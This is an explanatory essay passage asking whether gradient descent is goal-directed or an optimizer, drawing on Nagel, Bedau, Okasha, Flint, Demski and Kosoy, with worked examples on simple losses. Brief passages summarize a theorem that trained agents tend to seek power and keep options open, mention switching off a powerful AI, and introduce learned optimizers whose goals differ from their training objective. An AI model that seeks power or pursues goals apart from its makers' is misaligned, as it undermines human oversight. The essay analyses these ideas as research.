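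It is harder to say why the ball does not have feedback. In a shallow round bowl, the force on the ball is roughly proportional to its distance from the bottom, just as a simple error-correcting machine makes corrections proportional to its error. Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately studied only inputs and outputs, not inner structure, and an observer can't tell from the ball's motion alone whether a signal or a slope causes it. This makes it hard to rule out feedback on the grounds that the ball receives no signal from the bottom.

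The way feedback fails distinguishes gradient descent from a rolling ball more clearly. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light, overshoots, overcorrects and swings more and more widely until it misses. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes harder as a glass of water nears the mouth. Gradient descent fails in the same way when the step size is more than 2 divided by the curvature, because it applies a correction based on the old position for the whole step. A ball with friction can also roll past the bottom, but each swing is smaller than the last because the ball has no energy source to make the swings grow.

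### Persistence, plasticity and the marble in the bowl

Later writers tried to define goal-directedness by a system's organization. According to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), in 1950 Sommerhoff wanted an account that would cover people, organisms without intentions and machines, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel approved of that aim. Nagel described a goal-directed system's behaviour as plastic, meaning it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent, meaning it adjusts when something threatens to stop it. The standard example is the water content of mammals' blood, which the kidneys and muscles keep near 90%.

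Plasticity corresponds closely to Flint's basin of attraction, and persistence to robustness. The older account therefore faced the same difficulty, usually illustrated with a marble in a bowl. Nagel saw that almost any process that restores an equilibrium is plastic and persistent, and he thought a concept that applied so widely would be superfluous.

To exclude pendulums and marbles, Nagel added that the variables in a goal-directed system must be independent, so that any value of one could occur with any value of the others. A pendulum fails this condition because, by the laws of physics, its displacement determines the force pulling it back. He contrasted this with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the flow of steam. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so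 only the machine's construction links the two.

Nagel did not make it clear which variables had to be independent. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, worked through six versions of the extra condition and found a problem with each:

| Condition | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | Admits a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with temperature |
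| At least two independent forces restore the goal | Admits a steel pendulum above a magnet |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | Excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood |
| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | Excludes working goal-directed systems, since they balance disturbances |
| They are independent apart from the balance the system itself creates | Admits a marble in a bowl, because breaking the bowl destroys the balance |
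| The link between disturbance and correction is not simple or direct | Admits a pendulum whose length depends on traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

Gradient descent meets the fifth condition, which is Nagel's response to an earlier critic. In the square-root program, *x* and the slope are separate numbers in memory. When the program isn't running, each can take any value, and only the code links them.

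Bedau is right that a bowl's shape is also a matter of construction, since a different bowl would push the marble differently at each point. But unlike the marble and bowl, the program and the governor each contain a separate measurement that can be wrong. Someone can overwrite the slope in the program without changing *x*, which causes one bad step, and the governor's arms can stick and give the wrong correction. With the bowl intact, the only way to change its force on the marble is to move the marble.

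This still doesn't show that gradient descent has a goal. Gradient descent with momentum is called the heavy-ball method because its equations approximate those of a heavy ball rolling with friction. A programmer animating a marble in a bowl could write the same code, and the animation would also store a slope that someone could corrupt. Anyone who thinks that training is goal-directed but the animation is not needs to point to a difference other than how the numbers change.

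### Does a goal have to benefit something?

Bedau concluded that this "something" is value. A marble in a bowl has no goal. But suppose an animal had an organ that worked the same way and used it to keep its balance, or a surveyor used a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface was steady. The marble would move exactly as before, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because its behaviour would benefit the animal or the surveyor. The beneficiary must have interests of its own, which a plant has but a whirlpool in a bath does not.

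By this standard, a training run is part of a goal-directed system if it benefits the people who started it, and the animated marble might be too if it amused someone. Two identical runs could also be classified differently if one produced a useful model and the other continued on a forgotten server and benefited nobody. The condition is therefore unsuitable for predicting how a system will respond to a disturbance, since both runs would respond in the same way.

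Value also seems unnecessary for a goal. A smoker who searches the house for a lost cigarette is pursuing a goal, even if finding it benefits no one. Bedau could reply that searching is the kind of behaviour that usually benefits a person, but then this particular search no longer has to be beneficial.

### Representing the goal

Okasha also thinks that persistence and plasticity are not enough, partly because people often fail to show them. They switch goals or give up, and we still regard what they did as goal-directed. He adds that we can't always tell a system's goal from its behaviour. A salmon may be heading for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up and there is no end state for it to reach.

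Changing the constant 2 to −1 in the square-root program's slope calculation creates a similar case. The slope becomes 4*x*(*x*² + 1), and the program looks for a number whose square is −1. No real number has that property, so *x* moves from 1 towards 0 and stays there. An observer who saw only *x* would conclude that the target was 0, while someone who read the code would say that the program was looking for the square root of −1 and got as close as it could.

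Okasha suggests that goal-directed processes may all have an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. This state need not be conscious. The system could, for example, compare the represented goal with its actual condition and act to reduce the difference. The constant 2 in the program serves as this representation in a minimal way, while the marble contains nothing comparable. In supervised training, the right answers in the dataset serve as the representation.

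Something that looks like a representation of the goal doesn't count as one if the system never uses it. In the square-root program, the line that calculates (*x*² − 2)² also contains the constant 2, but the program never uses the result. Similarly, the loss that an engineer sees on a chart may play no part in the updates, which depend on the gradient.

Animal researchers have a test for this kind of sensitivity. As Okasha reports, Dickinson asked whether a rat that had learned to press a lever for food would still press it after the food had lost its appeal. If it did, he called the behaviour habitual. We can test gradient descent similarly by changing the right answer for the second training example from 6 to 4 during the run. The next update uses the new answer, and *w* moves toward 2 instead of 2.8. A trained model with frozen parameters would keep giving its old answers. But the marble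 would also move toward a new low point if someone reshaped the bowl, so the test distinguishes training from the trained model more clearly than from the marble.

Okasha allows that goal-directed systems may have no single property in common. Developing embryos, migrating birds and thermostats may seem alike only because they all remind people of someone trying to do something. If so, whether gradient descent has a goal is partly a question about human psychology, unlike the question of how well it recovers when disturbed.

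### Kosoy's objection: learning about an unknown environment

The reviewer Vanessa Kosoy called the words "despite perturbations" redundant, but her larger complaint about *The ground of optimization* was that Flint's definition leaves out something essential to AI. She summarized her view as "agency = optimization + learning", meaning that an agent can steer any environment in a broad class towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this condition, she argued, the study of dangerous optimization would have to include pandemics, runaway global warming and the collapse of the vacuum in a particle accelerator, all of which need quite different solutions from AI.

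A ball finds the bottom of whatever bowl someone drops it into, so working in many environments is not enough to make something an optimizing system. The system must also learn, meaning that it acts differently later because of what it found earlier. A ball doesn't learn in this sense, because if it rolls through a deep valley and comes to rest in a shallower one, it doesn't go back to the deeper one.

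Plain gradient descent keeps only its current parameters, so, like the ball, it can't compare the valley it is in with one it passed through earlier. Momentum adds a running average of past gradients, in which each gradient's influence typically fades within a few dozen steps. Adam also averages the squared gradients, often over a thousand steps or so. Neither average records how low the loss was in an earlier valley, so these methods can't make the comparison either.

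A training algorithm does learn about the data, because the parameters accumulate that information. The reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO can train an agent to walk or to play a video game, although PPO's code describes neither task. The algorithm and the agent together gather experience in an unfamiliar environment and use it to earn more reward there, so they meet Kosoy's condition when training succeeds. An algorithm that trains an image classifier on a fixed set of photographs also learns about its data, but during the run it steers only the parameters.

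Kosoy's second, less central objection was that a target set divides outcomes into good and bad, while an agent's preferences usually come in degrees. Richard Ngo, another commenter, gave the example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible and so has no final speed to aim for.

Some losses have no minimum. If the loss is e^(−*w*), gradient descent always increases *w*. With a step size of 0.1, a run from *w* = 0 reaches about 4.6 after 1,000 updates and 6.9 after 10,000. Cross-entropy behaves similarly when a network can classify all its training examples correctly. If someone resets *w* to 0, gradient descent increases it again.

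Flint worried that replacing target sets with preferences would make every system an optimizing system, since one can always invent preferences that fit whatever happens. He wanted to keep the requirement that a system recovers when disturbed. The run on e^(−*w*) meets that requirement even though *w* never converges. Flint's definition can still cover it if the target set is every *w* whose loss is below some chosen level, but that level is arbitrary.

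### Outcomes or computations?

Ngo went further and proposed defining optimization by the computation a system performs rather than by the outcomes it produces. In his first attempt at a definition, an agent is an optimizer if it uses abstractions to plan towards a goal.

His argument concerns the size of perturbations. Flicking a switch is a tiny physical change, but it can stop a powerful AI system from doing anything. To explain why this shouldn't make the system a weak optimizer, we have to treat the switch differently from an obstacle in the system's path. That requires knowing which part of the system does the optimizing, and Flint's definition was meant to work without that knowledge.

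Research on animals provides some support for looking at a system's internal workings. Okasha describes the hunting spider *Portia*, which takes long detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even losing sight of it on the way. Experiments found that the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view, although it seems to plan its route. An observer who judged only by the outcome would credit it with abilities it lacks, and would probably expect it to cope in places where the rule fails.

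By Ngo's first definition, neither the spider nor gradient descent is an optimizer. Gradient descent bases each update on the slope at the current parameters and does not predict where later updates will lead. In this respect, it resembles the amoeba described by Rosenblueth and colleagues, which moves towards the current position of a source, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be.

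Ngo recognized that his wording also excluded evolution and said it probably needed to be broader. A version that covered evolution would probably also cover gradient descent, since gradient descent calculates which small changes would reduce the loss, while evolution has to try out variants. But the animated marble becomes harder to exclude as the wording is broadened to include simple computations.

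The two approaches disagree most clearly about a program that solves for the minimum directly. For the loss with one parameter *w*, such a program could set the gradient, 5*w* − 14, equal to zero and return 2.8. A definition based on computation could count this as optimization. Flint's would not, because the program has no intermediate estimate that it could correct after a disturbance. Flint's definition is more useful for judging whether a system will overcome interference, but someone checking software for hidden planning would learn more from its computations.

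### Retargetability

Flint used retargetability to distinguish systems that are closer to agents: a small change to the system can give it a different target. The conclusion of *The ground of optimization* adds that the system should be equally robust after the change. The square-root program passes this test for many values, and so does training, but a ball in a valley fails. In the training example, changing the answer from 6 to 4, a one-bit change in binary, moved the target for *w* from 2.8 to 2.

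But some very simple devices pass this test too. If a marble run has a light gate at the top that leads to either of two bowls, a tiny push on the gate changes where the marble ends up, and the marble is just as stable there. The gate allows only two targets, while a number in a program allows a great many, so a useful measure would have to count the available targets as well as the size of the change.

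Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli gave a formal account in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). It applies to any procedure whose outcome depends on a list of numbers θ, such as the rewards for different behaviours. Let *f*(A | θ) be the probability that the outcome belongs to a group A. The procedure is retargetable from A to another group B if some rearrangement φ of the numbers always reverses a preference for A:

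if *f*(A | θ) > *f*(B | θ), then *f*(A | φθ) < *f*(B | φθ)

Suppose a training algorithm always produces a model that performs whichever of three behaviours earns the highest reward, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Group A contains the first behaviour, and group B contains the other two. Whenever the first behaviour has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of either other behaviour makes the algorithm produce that other behaviour instead. Two of the six possible orders therefore lead to a behaviour in A, and four lead to one in B.

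The theorem generalizes this count. If *n* rearrangements each reverse the preference for A, and they never turn two cases into the same one, then among all the rearrangements of any θ, B is favoured at least *n* times as often as A. Turner and Tadepalli used the theorem to argue that training will tend to produce agents that keep their options open, because such agents have more outcomes available to them.

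This account covers training algorithms. Here θ describes the reward or loss, and the outcome is what the trained model does. It doesn't matter how the algorithm works internally, but it must respond to the rearranged numbers. If an agent never comes across the third behaviour during training, a high reward for it will have no effect.

Formal retargetability doesn't separate training from a ball. Shaking a tray with three hollows until a ball settles in the deepest one satisfies the same condition, with depths in place of rewards. A procedure that ignores θ and picks one of the three behaviours at random also satisfies it. This procedure chooses A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, so it never prefers A and there is no preference for A to reverse. Flint requires the change to be tiny and the system to recover from disturbances both before and after it. Turner and Tadepalli require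 neither, because they were asking which outcomes are common across many possible goals.

### One problem or many

The square-root program has its problem written into the code, whereas a general training algorithm receives a loss and data from outside. Some criteria treat the two alike, and others don't:

| Criterion | Marble in a bowl | Square-root program | General training algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
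| Persistence and plasticity | yes | yes | yes, within limits |
| Active behaviour controlled by feedback | no | yes | yes |
| Benefit to something with interests | depends on its use | depends on its use | depends on its use |
| Inner representation of the goal | no | minimal: the constant 2 | yes: the loss and data |
| Retargeting by a tiny change | no | to some other square roots | to many other losses |
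| Optimization plus learning | no | no | yes, when it trains an agent in an environment |
| Planning with abstractions | no | no | no |

Given the loss (*x*² − 2)², the general algorithm performs the same updates as the square-root program, even if someone overwrites *x* during the run. The two differ only in what happens when someone supplies another problem. Persistence and feedback are therefore properties of a single run, while Kosoy's condition and formal retargetability concern how a procedure behaves across many runs.

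How easily someone can retarget a general training algorithm depends on what is already in the computer. If two datasets are on the disk, changing a few characters in a file name can switch the run from recognizing digits to recognizing animals. If the second dataset doesn't exist yet, someone has to collect and label thousands of photographs, so the change is no longer microscopic. Retargeting a marble means building another bowl, and the marble can still roll only on surfaces with two horizontal dimensions. A training algorithm accepts almost any loss whose gradient a computer can calculate, including losses with billions of parameters.

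## Is training a form of search, steering or selection?

Engineers describe training both as a search for good parameters and as steering the parameters toward lower loss. Others compare it to natural selection, with high loss in place of the hazards that kill badly adapted animals. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a search can discard a bad candidate and try another, while something that steers has to continue from wherever its last move left it.

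In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argued that "optimization" covers two kinds of process. A selection process tries candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs one of them. His main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that makes random changes to a candidate and applies a stricter standard for accepting them over time. A control process is like a heat-seeking missile, which uses sensors to steer. It flies only one path and can't undo a wrong turn.

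Demski described several typical differences:

- A selection process can try any candidate at any time, while a controller's earlier actions limit what it can do next.
- A selection process gets feedback on complete candidates, while a controller learns the full outcome only when it is too late to change it.
- Bad candidates do no harm in a selection process, because only the final output matters. Every action of a controller counts.

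These differences affect Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, which compares the actual outcome with all the possible ones. A selection process has explicit candidates, so one can compare its result with a candidate chosen at random. To apply the measure to a missile, one has to imagine the paths it didn't take and decide what an unguided missile would have done.

Demski offered no precise definition and found exceptions to each criterion he tried. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. So is a gambler who repeatedly chooses between slot machines with fixed odds. The gambler's past choices don't affect the odds, but every loss costs money. The criterion he liked best was whether only the end result matters (offline) or each result along the way does (online). Natural selection is an exception even to that, because it looks more like an online process, but he was sure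 it belongs under selection.

### Where training methods fall

Grid search is the clearest case of selection. It tries evenly spaced settings of the parameters and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The earlier model has one parameter, *w*, and its loss is lowest at 2.8. A grid from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5 has nine candidates, and the best is 3, with a loss of 0.5. The search could try the candidates in any order and get the same answer.

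Evolution strategies test slightly altered copies of the current parameters and then move the parameters towards the copies that did well. At *w* = 0, such a method might test 0.1 and −0.1, which have losses of 18.625 and 21.425. Dividing the difference between these losses by the distance between the two candidates gives −14, which is exactly the gradient at *w* = 0. The method tests real candidates, as a selection process should, but it then discards them and uses their losses to decide where to go next, which is a kind of steering.

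Demski placed stochastic gradient descent "solidly" under selection, although random batches give imperfect feedback. Engineers don't mind if the model is useless for millions of steps, as long as it ends up good. The loss at a given setting of the parameters also doesn't depend on how the run got there, at least when the data are fixed. Demski recognized that gradient descent considers only small changes to its latest candidate, and he regarded this as a controller working inside a search. Each evaluation takes computing time, so a good search has to choose well what to evaluate next.

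Inside the training loop, though, gradient descent looks much more like a thermostat than a search. It never compares two candidates, and it returns its last parameters even though, with random batches, those may be worse than some earlier ones. Engineers often add selection around the algorithm by saving copies during a run and keeping the one that makes the fewest errors on held-out data, or by running the whole process with several step sizes.

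Online learning, where a model keeps training while people use it, is closer to control. As Demski pointed out, few engineers would run stochastic gradient descent on a live website, because performance can drop sharply before it improves. The data may also change during training. Some offline training is partly like this too. With PPO, for example, earlier updates affect the data for later ones, even when researchers want only the finished agent.

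| Method | Tries out candidates | Effect of earlier steps | What matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | yes | none | the final output |
| Evolution strategies | yes, near the current parameters | they set where the next candidates lie | the final output |
| Gradient descent, offline | no, it uses the slope | they set where the next update starts | the final output |
| Gradient descent, online | no, it uses the slope | they set the next start and may change the data | every output |

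A method can be good at selection without being a robust optimizing system. Suppose the grid search above has just tested 3, and someone replaces its stored best candidate with 0 and the stored loss with 20. The only candidates left are 3.5 and 4, so the search returns 3.5 and never goes back to 3. Gradient descent would recover from the same change to *w*, because it steers from whatever value is in memory. The robustness that Flint's definition requires comes from the part of gradient descent that resembles control.

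### How much searching does gradient descent save?

David Manheim discussed Demski's distinction in 2019, and a commenter proposed comparing gradient descent with grid search. If a model has *N* parameters and the grid has *M* values for each, grid search has to test *Mᴺ* candidates. With ten parameters and ten values each, that is 10 billion. If there are no local minima, gradient descent might find the best point in roughly *M* steps. The commenter wondered, but wasn't sure, whether those *M* steps should count as *N* log *M* bits of optimization, the same amount as picking the best point on the grid.

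Manheim liked the intuition but thought it underrated gradient descent, whose final accuracy depends on the size of its last steps, not the spacing of a grid. The one-parameter model supports his point. With a step size of 0.1, each update halves the distance to 2.8, so 20 updates from *w* = 0 bring *w* within 0.000003 of it. A grid from 0 to 4 would need about 750,000 points to guarantee that accuracy. By Yudkowsky's measure, each update adds about one bit, since it halves the share of values that are at least as good. Twenty updates give about 20 bits, while picking the best of 20 grid points gives about 4.

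This advantage depends on the slope pointing towards the answer. On a loss with many valleys, gradient descent may settle in a poor one, and a coarse grid search might find a better one by testing a point inside it.

### Selective and predictive processes

*Optimisation* (2026), a post on how systems become good at achieving an outcome, makes a different distinction. Predictions about how to reach the outcome may guide a system's behaviour, or some process may have selected the behaviour because it reaches the outcome. A hacker who breaks into a secure computer relies on prediction, while bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic through selection. The post classifies gradient descent on Atari games as selective and a program that searches through possible moves in Connect Four as predictive. It describes AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learns from games it simulates, as a mixture.

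The post warns against mistaking one kind for the other. Someone who sees a selected behaviour as the product of prediction may assume that the system intends the result, or that it will still achieve it in unfamiliar circumstances. They may also miss how much computation went into finding the behaviour, because that computation happened earlier and elsewhere. The distinction isn't strict, since every predictive system ultimately came from selection. A commenter asked whether prediction might itself work internally by selection, with a mind considering several hypotheses and keeping those that fit best.

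Another commenter objected that gradient descent doesn't belong on the selective side. In the post's other examples, a population varies, some members die or lose out, and the survivors have more of some quality. Gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no competition. The commenter added that the difference could matter in practice, because evolution strategies appear to change a language model's behaviour differently from gradient descent.

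This is a fair description of the algorithm, but the post's warnings are mainly about the system that training produces. An Atari player trained by gradient descent may have habits that earned points in training without predicting the score, whether or not the algorithm ever had a population. We would have to study the trained player to find out whether it has only such habits. Selection can also produce systems that predict, as it did with humans, so we can't tell from the label "selective" how far a trained model will generalize.

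### When does natural selection follow the gradient?

One commenter answered the objection by saying that gradient descent and natural selection are the same "with a squint". On this view, all the possible small steps compete, and gradient descent picks the one that lowers the loss fastest. The commenter had also worked out simplified models of natural selection whose average behaviour follows the gradient. A version for *w* shows how this works.

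At each generation, a random mutation adds or subtracts 0.01 with equal probability. The mutant replaces its parent with probability

½ × (1 − change in loss)

At *w* = 0, adding 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.14, so that mutant survives about 57% of the time. Subtracting 0.01 raises the loss by about the same amount, so that mutant survives about 43% of the time. Averaged over both, *w* moves up by 0.0007 per generation. At *w* = 1.4, where the slope is half as steep, it moves up by 0.00035. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.00005 would make exactly these moves. In general,

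average change = −*b* × σ² × gradient

where σ² is the variance of the mutations in each parameter, and *b* measures how strongly a change in loss affects survival.

The formula holds in the limit of very small mutations, where the loss is nearly a straight line over the distance of one mutation. It also makes these assumptions:

- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- The chance of survival changes smoothly with the loss.
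- The loss of one individual doesn't depend on the others.
- Each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears.

The commenter relaxed the last assumption in another model, where several mutations spread at once and individuals can pass genes to others that aren't their offspring. This model also follows the gradient on average when mutations are small.

If only improvements survive, the move is still in the right direction, but its size is wrong. In the example, *w* moves up by an average of 0.005 per generation at both 0 and 1.4, although the slopes differ. A critic of the supposed equivalence similarly pointed out that the effective step size in such a model can depend on the length of the gradient, and that the noise doesn't have the same distribution as noise from random batches.

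The noise matters a great deal when there are many parameters. In a model with a million of them, only about a thousandth of the length of a typical random mutation lies along the gradient. The rest is perpendicular to the gradient and cancels out only over a very large number of mutations. Gradient descent calculates the direction directly, so it doesn't need to average over mutations.

With large mutations, the two processes can end in different places. In the earlier loss with two valleys, a single mutation of −2 could take a population from the valley at *y* = 1 to the one at *y* = −1. Gradient descent with a small step size can't make that move, because it never climbs the ridge between them.

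These models also leave out many features of real natural selection, including separate species, sexual selection, learning within a lifetime and conflicts between genes in the same genome. They assume a fixed measure of fitness, whereas in nature what counts as fit changes as other organisms evolve, so a species can keep adapting without becoming better by any lasting standard. The closest parallel in machine learning is an agent that trains against copies of itself, since its task gets harder as it improves.

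The mathematics shows that two different mechanisms can produce the same average movement, but that doesn't make gradient descent a selection process. A ball rolling through syrup also follows the gradient, and we could equally describe its possible directions as competing steps, of which it takes the steepest. The objection that gradient descent has no population therefore still holds as a claim about mechanism.

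### Update rules as optimal policies

If gradient descent is a form of steering, we can ask how well it steers. In *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025) treat an update rule as a policy for moving across a partly observed loss surface. They define an objective over the trajectory and derive the update rule that minimizes it.

For a single step, the cost is

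(length of the step)² ÷ (2 × step size) + loss after the step

The first part penalizes long steps, since local information becomes unreliable further away. At *w* = 0, the predicted loss after a step of length *d*, using only the slope, is 20 − 14*d*. With a step size of 0.1, the penalty plus the predicted loss is lowest at *d* = 1.4, which is the first update of gradient descent. Including the curvature in the prediction shortens the best step to about 0.93. Also removing the penalty gives Newton's method, whose step of 2.8 takes *w* straight to the minimum.

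Vastola and colleagues then consider a whole path instead of a single step. They add up the penalty on fast movement and the loss at every moment, and give less weight to costs that lie further in the future. When the loss is a simple bowl, the distance to the minimum shrinks exponentially along the best path, at a rate of

√(γ²/4 + *cS*) − γ/2

Here γ is the discount rate, *S* is the curvature, and *c* combines the step size with the weight of the loss. When γ is large, only the near future matters, and the best path is close to gradient flow. The best path is faster without discounting. With *S* = 5 and *c* = 1, the rate for *w* is about 2.24 without discounting and 0.48 at γ = 10.

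Long horizons also reduce the differences in convergence speed between directions. Under gradient descent, a direction with four times the curvature converges four times as fast, but with no discounting it converges only twice as fast. Vastola and colleagues call the rule without discounting "ballistic". In tests on small image classifiers, an approximate version generally did better than stochastic gradient descent and either about as well as Adam or worse. The approximation replaces curvature with a running average of squared gradients, which Adam also uses, so its success is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

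The paper summarizes these results by saying that gradient descent comes from short-horizon optimization and momentum from longer-horizon planning. The momentum claim needs qualifying because, although the best path obeys an equation with a momentum term, the momentum grows over time and the force points uphill, the reverse of a heavy ball with friction. The equation leads to the minimum only from one exact starting speed, which is about 6.26 when *w* starts at 0, *c* = 1 and there is no discounting. At a starting speed of 6, *w* reaches only about 2.0 before it turns back and heads towards minus infinity.

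Unlike ordinary momentum, the ballistic rule needs a special starting speed and uses only the slope and curvature at the current position, not past gradients. A longer horizon clearly speeds up progress in flat directions, as momentum does.

Elsewhere in the theory, the traveller uses memory of past gradients because it is uncertain about the loss surface. It sees the loss only on random batches, and the training loss is an imperfect guide to the loss on new data. Vastola and colleagues assume that the traveller estimates the local slope and curvature and revises these estimates as new gradients arrive. With particular assumptions about how the slope and curvature drift and how gradient noise reflects curvature, they derive a rule close to Adam.

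They also give a reason for the random resets that helped networks keep learning in the experiments by Dohare and colleagues. They argue that uncertainty about a weight should grow if the loss hardly depends on it, and that resetting the weight is one way to increase that uncertainty.

### Does an optimal rule plan ahead?

In this theory, a learning rule is "optimal" if it has the lowest total cost, given a chosen penalty on movement, a discount rate and a set of beliefs about the loss surface. A different cost would make a different rule optimal. Most of the derivations treat the surface as a simple bowl near the current parameters. The cost leaves out memory and computing time, which are usually why engineers choose gradient descent over Newton's method. Vastola and colleagues acknowledge these omissions and present the framework as a way to understand why features of known rules might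 be useful.

None of this shows that gradient descent plans. Its code contains no discount rate or model of future losses, and it doesn't compare paths; the researchers did that when they derived the rule. Physicists can use similar mathematics to derive a rolling ball's motion from a single quantity calculated over its whole path, but this doesn't mean the ball considers alternatives. Even within the theory, gradient descent is the rule that results when future losses are given almost no weight.

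One of the paper's examples shows what planning would involve. On a loss with two valleys of different depths, gradient descent goes to the shallower one. The best long-horizon path reaches the deeper one by crossing the ridge between them, where the loss is higher. To find this path, Vastola and colleagues fixed its end point in advance and used gradient descent to adjust all the points in between to reduce the total cost. Planning here meant running an optimization algorithm over entire paths, with knowledge of the surface that a training run doesn't have.

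### Programs that solve the problem in one go

In response to *The ground of optimization*, John Wentworth objected that not all optimizers work step by step. His example was a program that minimizes a convex function algebraically, like the one described earlier that solves 5*w* − 14 = 0 and returns 2.8. Manheim noticed the same gap in Demski's scheme and proposed "direct solution" as a third category beside selection and control, though a commenter thought it belonged under selection.

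*The ground of optimization* doesn't discuss such a program, but it suggests two replies. The first relies on Flint's insistence that the system is the physical computer, not the mathematical problem. The computer passes through a series of configurations while the solver runs, as a commenter argued in defending the definition. The output's memory cell may hold any number at the start and holds 2.8 at the end, so the computer moves from a large set of configurations into a small one.

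Wentworth answered that the same is true of any deterministic program that outputs something, so a program that always writes 7 would also be an optimizing system. The commenter accepted this, but Wentworth thought a definition of optimization should explain why the solver optimizes in a much stronger sense than an arbitrary program.

The robustness test helps only a little. If someone overwrites the output cell before the solver writes to it, the answer is still 2.8. But if someone changes the stored 14 to 10 just before the final division, the solver returns 2, and nothing corrects the mistake. If the solver ran in a loop that started again from the original function, the next pass would restore 2.8. Such a loop makes the solver an optimizing system for as long as it runs, but it does the same for the program that writes 7.

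The other reply is to accept that the solver is not an optimizing system. Flint already classes a neural network that identifies faces in a single pass as an intelligent system but not an optimizing one. This reply is better because it keeps the definition from covering every program with an output. But it also means the definition can't be a complete account of optimization. The definition covers processes that correct their own course, and Wentworth's solver is an optimizer only in Skalse's computational sense.

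A system can have either property without the other, or both. The program that writes 7 in a loop maintains an outcome without solving anything, and the one-shot solver finds the minimum of many functions but doesn't maintain the result. Gradient descent does both, as does Newton's method run in a loop. On the loss for *w*, each Newton update performs the same algebra as the solver and sets *w* to 2.8 from any starting value, so it corrects an overwritten *w* in one step.

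## Which part of a training process does the optimizing?

Some older definitions counted Filan's liver as an optimizer of his bank balance, because he could not work to make money without it. *The ground of optimization* argues instead that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, with a high bank balance as the target, and that the question of whether the liver is an optimizer has no answer. Similarly, a car stops when its fuel pump fails, but nobody would call the pump the part that does the travelling. Asking which part of a training process does the optimizing may be the same kind of mistake as asking which part of a car does the travelling.

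Flint claims only that such questions don't always have an answer. A robot moving a vase can be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, but a tree can't. We can find out which one a training process resembles by removing or altering one part at a time and checking whether the run still reaches its target.

### Altering one part at a time

The model with one parameter *w* and two training examples is small enough to test completely. With a step size of 0.1, an undisturbed run takes *w* to 2.8.

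| Part | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | overwrite *w* with 100 | *w* returns to 2.8 |
| Update code | delete it | *w* stays where it is |
| Update code | reverse its sign | *w* moves away from 2.8 without limit |
| Update code | replace it with Newton's method | *w* reaches 2.8 in one update |
| Loss | stop reporting its value | no effect |
| Loss | use the size of each error instead of its square | *w* ends up close to 3 |
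| Data | remove the second example | *w* goes to 2 |
| Hardware | cut the power | the run ends, and *w* is lost unless someone saved it |
| Staff | send everyone home | no effect unless something else fails |

A training run needs its update code, data and hardware, just as the worker needs a liver, so removing parts doesn't single out an optimizer. Altering them is more informative. The run reverses changes only to the parameter, *w*. The loss and data determine where *w* ends up, while quite different update code can take it to the same place. This process therefore has high duality, although the side that acts on *w* has several parts with different functions.

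In a neural network, it is harder to separate the part that optimizes from the part being optimized, because the parameters help compute one another's gradients. For example, if training adjusts two numbers *u* and *v* to make their product equal *y*, the gradient for *u* is (*uv* − *y*) × *v*. If *v* is close to zero, *u* hardly moves, however large the error is. If both are exactly zero, neither ever moves again. So training adjusts *v*, but *v* is also part of the mechanism that adjusts *u*. This fits the experiments by Dohare and colleagues, in which a long-trained network learned less well than a fresh one under the same algorithm.

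### Loops around the training loop

Parameter updates are usually the innermost of several loops. The next loop out is the search for good hyperparameters, the settings that the update rule uses but doesn't adjust, such as the step size. An engineer or a program trains the model several times with different settings and keeps the best result. After 20 updates from *w* = 0, the loss is about 2.9 with a step size of 0.01, 0.4 with 0.1, and more than 200 million with 0.5, so the search keeps 0.1.

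This outer loop corrects an error that the inner loop can't. If someone sets the step size to 0.5, every update makes *w* worse, but the search discards that run. However, someone who edits the search's record of results can make it choose the wrong run.

Engineers form another loop when they watch a run and restart it after a failure. (Harris treated the engineer as a separate party who delegates work to gradient descent.) Suppose a second program supervises the square-root program, saving *x* every 200 updates and reloading the last saved copy after a crash. At update 200, it saves 1.387. If someone then overwrites *x* with 23, a change the square-root program could not recover from alone, the value grows until Python stops with an error. The supervisor then reloads 1.387, and the run continues to √2.

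The supervisor doesn't help with every error. If someone overwrites *x* with −1, the program finishes normally at −√2, and nothing triggers a restart. Overwriting *x* with 0 ends the loop at once, also without a restart. And if the supervisor saves a copy just after *x* became 23, it reloads a bad value after every crash. The protection the outer loop gives depends on which failures it can detect and whether it still has a good copy.

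Engineers used the same kind of loop when they trained Google's language model PaLM. According to their paper, the loss jumped suddenly about 20 times, and they responded by restarting from a copy saved before the jump and skipping some batches of data. The training algorithm alone can't go back to saved parameters or choose which data to leave out, so this part of the run's robustness belongs to the larger system of algorithm, saved copies and staff.

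The loops also have different targets. Parameter updates reduce the loss on the training data. A hyperparameter search usually compares models on data held out from training, and engineers want a model that people can use. Engineers may therefore stop a run whose training loss is still falling, so a wider loop can halt a narrower one as well as protect it.

### When the trained model is an optimizer

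These loops all act on the model from outside, but a model can also run an optimization algorithm itself. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system's makers optimized it to do from what the system optimizes for. The optimizer of Filan's bottle cap was the designer, who searched for a cap that worked, and the cap runs no algorithm. Similarly, a training algorithm gives an image classifier a low error rate, but the classifier generally doesn't search for anything.

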